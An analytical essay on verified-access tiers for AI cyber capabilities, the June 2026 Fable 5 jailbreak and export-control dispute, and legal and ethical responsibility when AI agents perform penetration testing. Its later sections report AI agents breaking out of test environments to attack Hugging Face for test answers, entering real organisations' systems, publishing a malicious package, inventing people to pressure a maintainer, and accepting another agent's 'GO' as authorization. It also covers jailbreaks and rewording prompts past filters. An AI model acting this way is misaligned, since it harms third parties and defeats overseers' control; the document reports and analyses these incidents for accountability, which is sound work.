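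Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. A testing firm must show one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for a vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Specialized Access is for teams authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

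OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI says individuals who want Blue need a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in. They must also pass a government ID check and the kind of customer screening that banks do (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Organisations verify their business through an outside company and then wait for OpenAI's own review (OpenAI, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

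Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newer GPT-6.2 models, they face the same safeguards as everyone else, and individuals can't apply for Red. Anthropic is more generous, since Defense Access includes its latest Mythos model, though with more blocks than the higher tiers.

Anthropic measured the effect of those blocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. Without verified access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access is meant to exclude offensive work like these challenges, so the test is poor evidence of how often the filters would interrupt a malware analyst. It does show how much more a testing firm can do with the same model than an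 individual can.

### Who gains from identity checks, and who loses

Identity checks mainly guard against beginners, who couldn't attack much without the model, whereas a skilled intruder uses it to save time. Asking for a passport will put off many beginners, and it gives investigators a name if one attacks anyway. The checks won't stop everyone. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to get access to Mythos while it was still restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

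Restricting a powerful model is also supposed to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get an equally capable one. Glasswing has only partly achieved this. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the number of patches released at just over 9,300, about seven for every hundred vulnerabilities found. The partners' data came from only 33 organisations, and many repairs may have been under way. But early access helps defenders little if they can't repair vulnerabilities as fast as they find them. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk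 enough.

Access restrictions fall heavily on independent researchers. Bounty programmes often want a working demonstration of a flaw, so Leila, an independent researcher, needs to show that an attack succeeds. Anthropic allows her to validate vulnerabilities under Defense Access but reserves exploit development for organisations, and a filter may decide which of the two her request counts as. She could have ten credits in the CVE catalogue and still be ineligible for Red Team Access, while a firm can use one recent credit as proof when it applies. A student with no reports is even worse off, because she may need a track record to get the tools that would help her build one.

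Developers have reasons to favour organisations, since an employer can run background checks, control the computers its testers use and confirm that somebody authorised each test. But a bounty platform already has a record of which systems Leila may attack and what she has reported before. It could vouch for her for the length of one programme, which would give the developer much of the assurance it gets from an employer.

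A mistaken rejection is also harder on someone without a company to support them. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user complains of failing verification despite passing the identity check. The reply was that the programme allowed no retries or appeals and that nobody could explain the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bounty hunter, describes an identity check that kept failing and restarting. These two complaints can't show how common such problems are.

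Approved users also complain about the restrictions. Antipov reports that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, so researchers spend time rewording prompts. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding testers towards Chinese models they can download and run without anyone's approval. If he is right, developers are losing the users they could most easily have monitored. But some researchers use AI only to prepare for work they do themselves, and don't find the filters much of an obstacle. Others would avoid an outside service even if its filters were better. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the company Crowdfense, said his colleagues prefer local models for finding and exploiting bugs because the material stays on their own machines.

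### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Applicants know they are asking a company for access, but a government can also take it away. In June 2026 the US government did so for everyone at once, including organisations that Anthropic had already vetted.

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with stricter safeguards than it had ever used. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite those safeguards and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw.

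Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called officials including the Treasury Secretary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*. On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to take the models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. A source close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to decide and received no details of the risk.

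The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5.21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

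By Sunday Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, had organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. It asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories that evening, including Chris Wysopal, who had testified to the Senate with L0pht in 1998. The number later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

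The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so, and that defenders would lose more than attackers. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes their claim that AI had been finding bugs at "superhuman levels since last year". Their signatures are good evidence that security professionals valued these models, but most of them hadn't read Amazon's report, so the signatures are weak evidence about what Amazon had found.

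On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the arrangement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.

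### Whether it was a jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities and runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that this was "not a guardrail bypass". She thought no one could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code.

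David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June, saying that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious.

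Amazon's technique was a jailbreak in the usual sense of the word, and Moussouris is wrong to say otherwise. After Fable 5 refused a request, the researchers found another way to get work that Anthropic had configured it to refuse. Anthropic later called the jailbreak minor. It had set its filters to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, and it said the technique had worked only on those probably harmless requests.

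Moussouris has the better argument about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one exploit that had been demonstrated, and all eight could produce it. The bypass would have been as serious as Sacks claimed only if it had unlocked a capability that set Mythos apart, and he offered no public evidence that it did.

Most of the evidence on the other side came from Anthropic or people it had consulted, although Hindustan Times reports that independent researchers who analysed the report also concluded that Amazon hadn't fully jailbroken the model. In late June, CNAS still described the severity as contested. It also pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, which means the safeguards could be beaten whether or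 not Amazon had done so.

The two accounts of the "refusal" may both be true. An executive with 90 minutes and no details could reasonably decline to shut down a product, and an official who believed a weapon was loose could call that a refusal to fix it. Moussouris had also predicted a repair would harm defenders. The new filter proved that Anthropic could block the technique, but it harmed defenders about as much as she had expected, as she complained in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

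The government may have had concerns besides the bypass. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says they never raised this in talks about the jailbreak. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility to the company had played a part. Kahn cites an unnamed source who said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

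### Secrecy, munitions and restraint

Moussouris ended her July post with the old security research rule that "security through obscurity" doesn't work, meaning that owners shouldn't rely on attackers not knowing about a weakness. In her view, the bugs are dangerous, and weakening the models that find them leaves the bugs in place. L0pht made much the same case against Microsoft.

The rule fits this dispute imperfectly, because restricting a model withholds a tool rather than hiding a particular flaw, much as a researcher does when she publishes a warning without the exploit. The rule applies better to how officials handled the evidence, since Anthropic says they described the bypass to it only verbally. They also didn't follow the customs of coordinated disclosure, which allow days even when the deadline is urgent; Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes. Officials could answer that a company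 can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, while a software maker can't do that with programs already on its customers' machines.

Moussouris also compared the directive with US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. She recalled that those controls led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption, which attackers exploited. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed a few lines of encryption code on a T-shirt, with a notice that the shirt was a munition and couldn't leave the country. Moussouris proposed a new shirt for people who ask a model to repair code.

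Back's shirt made the controls look absurd because anyone could copy the code. Fable 5 can't be copied that way, and the government did manage to cut it off. The comparison is stronger if anyone can download a foreign model that does the same work, as the signatories said of the Chinese model Kimi. Another difference is that Mythos can help someone break into a stranger's computer, which encryption can't do.

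A closer precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and of technology with both civil and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they covered the sharing of vulnerability reports. Moussouris was in the US group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. That history supports careful drafting more than a lack of controls. The June directive was not carefully drafted, and it shut out Anthropic's own foreign staff.

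The administration's side could argue for restraint in releasing dangerous tools, as Ranum and the Anti-Security movement had in different ways. A much better argument for restraint came from inside Anthropic three months before the directive.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic and a well-respected security hacker, was known for doubting grand claims about AI. In 2019 he thought OpenAI was unreasonable to suggest that its model GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release. In March 2026, a few weeks after getting access to Mythos, he showed an audience of security experts how he had used Anthropic's AI to find serious bugs in Linux and in the publishing software Ghost. He had never found a bug in either before. He told them that current models were probably better vulnerability researchers than he was, and that the balance between attackers and defenders was probably ending.

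Two days later Carlini wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." His reason was that it was the first model able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale. His position differs from the Anti-Security one because he wanted a delay and was showing other professionals what was coming. It also answers part of the objection about obscurity, since defenders who know about a flaw can still need several months to fix it.

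In June Anthropic sent Carlini to Washington to help argue for Fable's return. He may not have changed his mind, since he had written "yet" and Fable was a version of Mythos with safeguards. But his March memo is more persuasive evidence of what he believed, because in it he advised his employer to hold back a product it could have sold, and in June he was speaking for that employer.

### Changes after June

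Anthropic responded to the episode by proposing a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on going beyond existing tools because weaker models could do the same work, but its score for ease of discovery would be higher now that journalists have described it. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne where outsiders can report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

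CNAS proposed similar measures but wanted two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. This seems better because a developer has an interest in grading its own failures as minor. A government test across several models would also have shown within days whether Fable 5 was unusual.

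The companies still set the terms of access, and they revise them often. Anthropic will require stronger sign-in methods for Defense Access from 15 December 2026, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It warns that Red Team Access reviews are taking longer than the planned two weeks because so many organisations have applied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used to apply its standard safeguards to every Blue user. OpenAI relaxed that rule in late November, and Blue users can now get fewer refusals from Astra if they work inside an organisation approved for Red. The change doesn't apply to Leila because she works alone.

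## Responsibility when an AI agent does the testing

Suppose Leila, the bounty hunter, gives an AI agent the travel company's bounty rules and tells it to look for flaws while she sleeps. The agent, which chooses its own steps, follows a link from the booking website to a small hotel's server and breaks in. The hotel never agreed to testing, Leila didn't choose that step, and nobody can sue the agent or ban it from a hackers' meetup.

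A human penetration tester has at least four duties under custom and contract: to stay in scope, avoid harming third parties, stop when something goes wrong, and tell the people affected. When an agent does the testing, these duties may fall to the developer that made the model, the evaluator that designed the test, or the operator, who starts the agent, can switch it off, and may also have set the task.

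### What changes when software chooses the steps

Older testing tools do much the same thing on every run, attack only the targets a tester gives them, and take skill to use. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, argue that agents loosen all these limits at once. An agent's steps vary from run to run, nobody can list its possible effects beforehand, and beginners can use it without the training that also teaches testers the trade's ethics. With older tools, one limit could make up for the lack of another. An ordinary network scanner could wreck a power plant's controls, for example, but few people have access to them.

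Happe and colleagues start from the rule that people who delegate a task remain responsible for what they could foresee. A user therefore cannot pass all the responsibility to the maker of the tool or the model, unless one of those makers hid something malicious in it. Happe and colleagues also consider the philosopher Luciano Floridi's stricter view that everyone who helped cause a harm is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.

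They object to the stricter view with a thought experiment. A toolmaker builds a testing agent with the best safeguards available, and a user later swaps in a stronger model that defeats them in a way nobody could have predicted. The toolmaker helped cause the result, but it seems unfair to blame her for something she couldn't have foreseen or prevented. If that is right, Leila's blame for the hotel depends on whether she could have expected the agent to stray from its task. Before the summer of 2026, she might have been able to say she didn't expect it.

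### Three tests that reached outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the hacking test they were taking. OpenAI had built the models and was running the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had supplied the test environments. The prompts said there was no internet access, but it was on because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred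 rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise for AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

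Happe and colleagues write that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, broke out of their sandboxes and devised new exploits. According to Anthropic's report, however, its models used an open connection and basic techniques. The difference affects who has to fix what. OpenAI's containment failed, Anthropic and Irregular didn't check theirs, and AISI chose not to block internet access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating the three events as one will lead to the wrong remedy.

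### Setting a scope and protecting outsiders

A human tester follows the customs of her field when her instructions leave something out. Nobody has to tell her not to invent colleagues who vouch for her. Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where the models could search, and AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI says such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

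Anthropic thinks clearly stating the scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) is less optimistic, because goals in human language are "always underspecified" and an agent can satisfy the wording in a way nobody wanted. The evaluator should still write the scope down, but the operator has to enforce it by restricting what the agent can reach.

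OpenAI's records show why words alone are a weak safeguard. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. A second agent paused over the same problem until another agent posted "GO", then wrote that authorization had arrived. A human tester would know that only Hugging Face, not a colleague, could give permission to enter its servers. Developers are responsible for teaching models this, and OpenAI says it is now building training exercises to do so.

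Evaluators also need to set tasks that an agent can finish within the scope. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. A penetration tester who finds nothing can report that and stop, but these agents rarely gave up. Some of AISI's prompts also wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

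AISI reported unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave.

Whoever connects the agent to the internet has the greatest duty to protect third parties, because outsiders have no say in the test. The open-source maintainer became AISI's final safeguard without knowing it. Maintainers elsewhere were already dealing with large numbers of AI-written bug reports. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

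### Who can stop the test

A tester who finds herself in a stranger's database should close it and call her client. Anthropic's three models handled that situation differently. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company in four runs, and in each it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one.

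Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. One agent holding back also doesn't protect anyone if others continue. Several OpenAI agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and one called it "clearly unethical", but the attack went ahead. The duty to stop therefore has to rest with people who can end the whole test.

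AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July and nobody was watching the tests live. OpenAI had much longer to act, because one of its teams saw in late May that agents were leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp how serious this was, and the tests resumed. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

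OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that they took place in under two days. At that pace, about six a minute, agents could take about 180 more actions during a 30-minute check.

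Happe and colleagues want a human to oversee agents whenever they run outside "contained test-beds". Exempting contained test-beds is a problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic both thought theirs were contained. A person can't sensibly approve each step when an agent takes six actions a minute, and Happe and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a machine's suggestions. It would be more practical to require approval whenever an agent tries to contact a new outside system. Happe and colleagues also point out that human approval guards only against accidents, since a criminal would approve the attack.

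### Telling the people affected

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. When it published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations. The other two hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April, so one victim's systems may have been exposed for about three months before anyone told it.

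Hugging Face discovered the breach of its own systems, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. While Hugging Face was investigating, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack code, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so the company's staff used a model they could run themselves. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions.

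AISI notified GitHub, where the agent had approached the maintainer, before publishing its report on 4 August. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed a breach of its terms of service.

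The operator should carry this duty, because it has the records and may be the only party that knows what happened. Happe and colleagues recommend building logs into agents for this reason, and say that a flaw found by an agent should be disclosed in the same way as one found by a person. If an outside evaluator holds the records, the contract should specify who carries out the duty.

The law does little to enforce any of this, and a company whose AI agents break into another organisation's systems may not have to report it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says that organisations suffering an AI-driven breach have the same duties to report it as before. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that no current policy on advanced models would have required anyone to alert the public or a government. According to KQED, California's law on such models covers only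 incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test.

Outside review could make up for some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the week before Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account to judge whether OpenAI stopped and told people soon enough. Anthropic and AISI also planned reviews by METR, and Anthropic's was to include every transcript.

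### Good faith and a test meant to stay contained

The Justice Department's definition of good-faith research requires the work to be "designed to avoid any harm", which helps an operator who planned a sealed test but whose agent got out through bad luck. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* defends OpenAI on similar grounds, arguing that developers routinely remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, much as carmakers crash cars on purpose, and that OpenAI had tried to contain its models.

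However, the definition protects people who enter a computer solely to test or fix its security, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face to find test answers. Cohen and colleagues also argue that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and any route to the internet. They advise companies to record their reasons before removing a safeguard. This record could help show that the company took care, though it would also show what the company knew.

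Their criminal theory relies on a provision that punishes someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, but recklessness about the damage isn't enough if nobody intended the access. They cite the conviction of Robert T. Morris for his 1988 worm, but Morris chose to release his program onto other people's machines. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* compares the problem to a dog attack. The law can treat an owner who orders the attack as the attacker, but OpenAI gave no such order.

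Civil claims look more promising. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Matthew Tokson describes two approaches. Under a negligence test, the company would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it would have to pay regardless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes another law professor, Anat Lior, who thinks developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models.

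Whether an organisation took care is a better test of responsibility than whether it acted in good faith, because good faith depends on what it believed. One OpenAI team had seen the warning signs, but the leaders responding in July hadn't understood them. If only the leaders' beliefs count, a company that passes warnings on badly will look more innocent than one that passes them on well. Good faith may be a reason not to imprison anyone, but it is a poor reason to make Hugging Face cover the costs.

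Each incident also makes surprise a weaker excuse. Ryan Calo, a law professor who doubts that a criminal case would succeed, told AFP that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now. AISI's agents misbehaved from 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. That is very little time to redesign a testing programme, but stopping one took AISI only an hour. AISI admits that it didn't revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

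### Whether an independent hacker would have been forgiven

Above the Law says that humans "would go to prison" for what OpenAI's models did. It cites the case of Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts and up to 35 years in prison for downloading academic articles in bulk, and who died before his trial. The law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees that US law would ordinarily prohibit a person from doing this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". In early August he said his company wouldn't take legal action for the time being, though he wanted lawmakers to address the problem.

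Above the Law's comparison with Swartz is imperfect because he meant to download the articles, while nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face. A closer comparison is with an independent tester who made the same mistake as OpenAI. Suppose Leila had run her agent at home, wrongly believing that she had cut off its internet access, and it had broken into Hugging Face. In principle she would have OpenAI's defence, that she never intended the access, though an invented case can't show what a prosecutor would do.

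Leila would find it much harder to prove. OpenAI could call in a security firm, publish a 37-page technical report and offer its victim access to special models. She might have to explain a half-understood log to the police after they had taken her computer. Hugging Face would also have less reason to stay on good terms with her. But a company with a security department should meet a higher standard than one person with a laptop, so treating them equally might still be too lenient on OpenAI.

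The lenient treatment of OpenAI may not last. By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve documents about the incident. An executive order signed in June tells the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order could apply to Leila as easily as to OpenAI.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the story of an AI going rogue is self-serving hype that pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The story also draws attention away from the people who chose the test and its safeguards. Mishcon de Reya asks whether Britain should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The offence would be about what the operator did before the agent started, so neither Leila nor a large company could defend against the charge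 just by saying that the agent chose the target.
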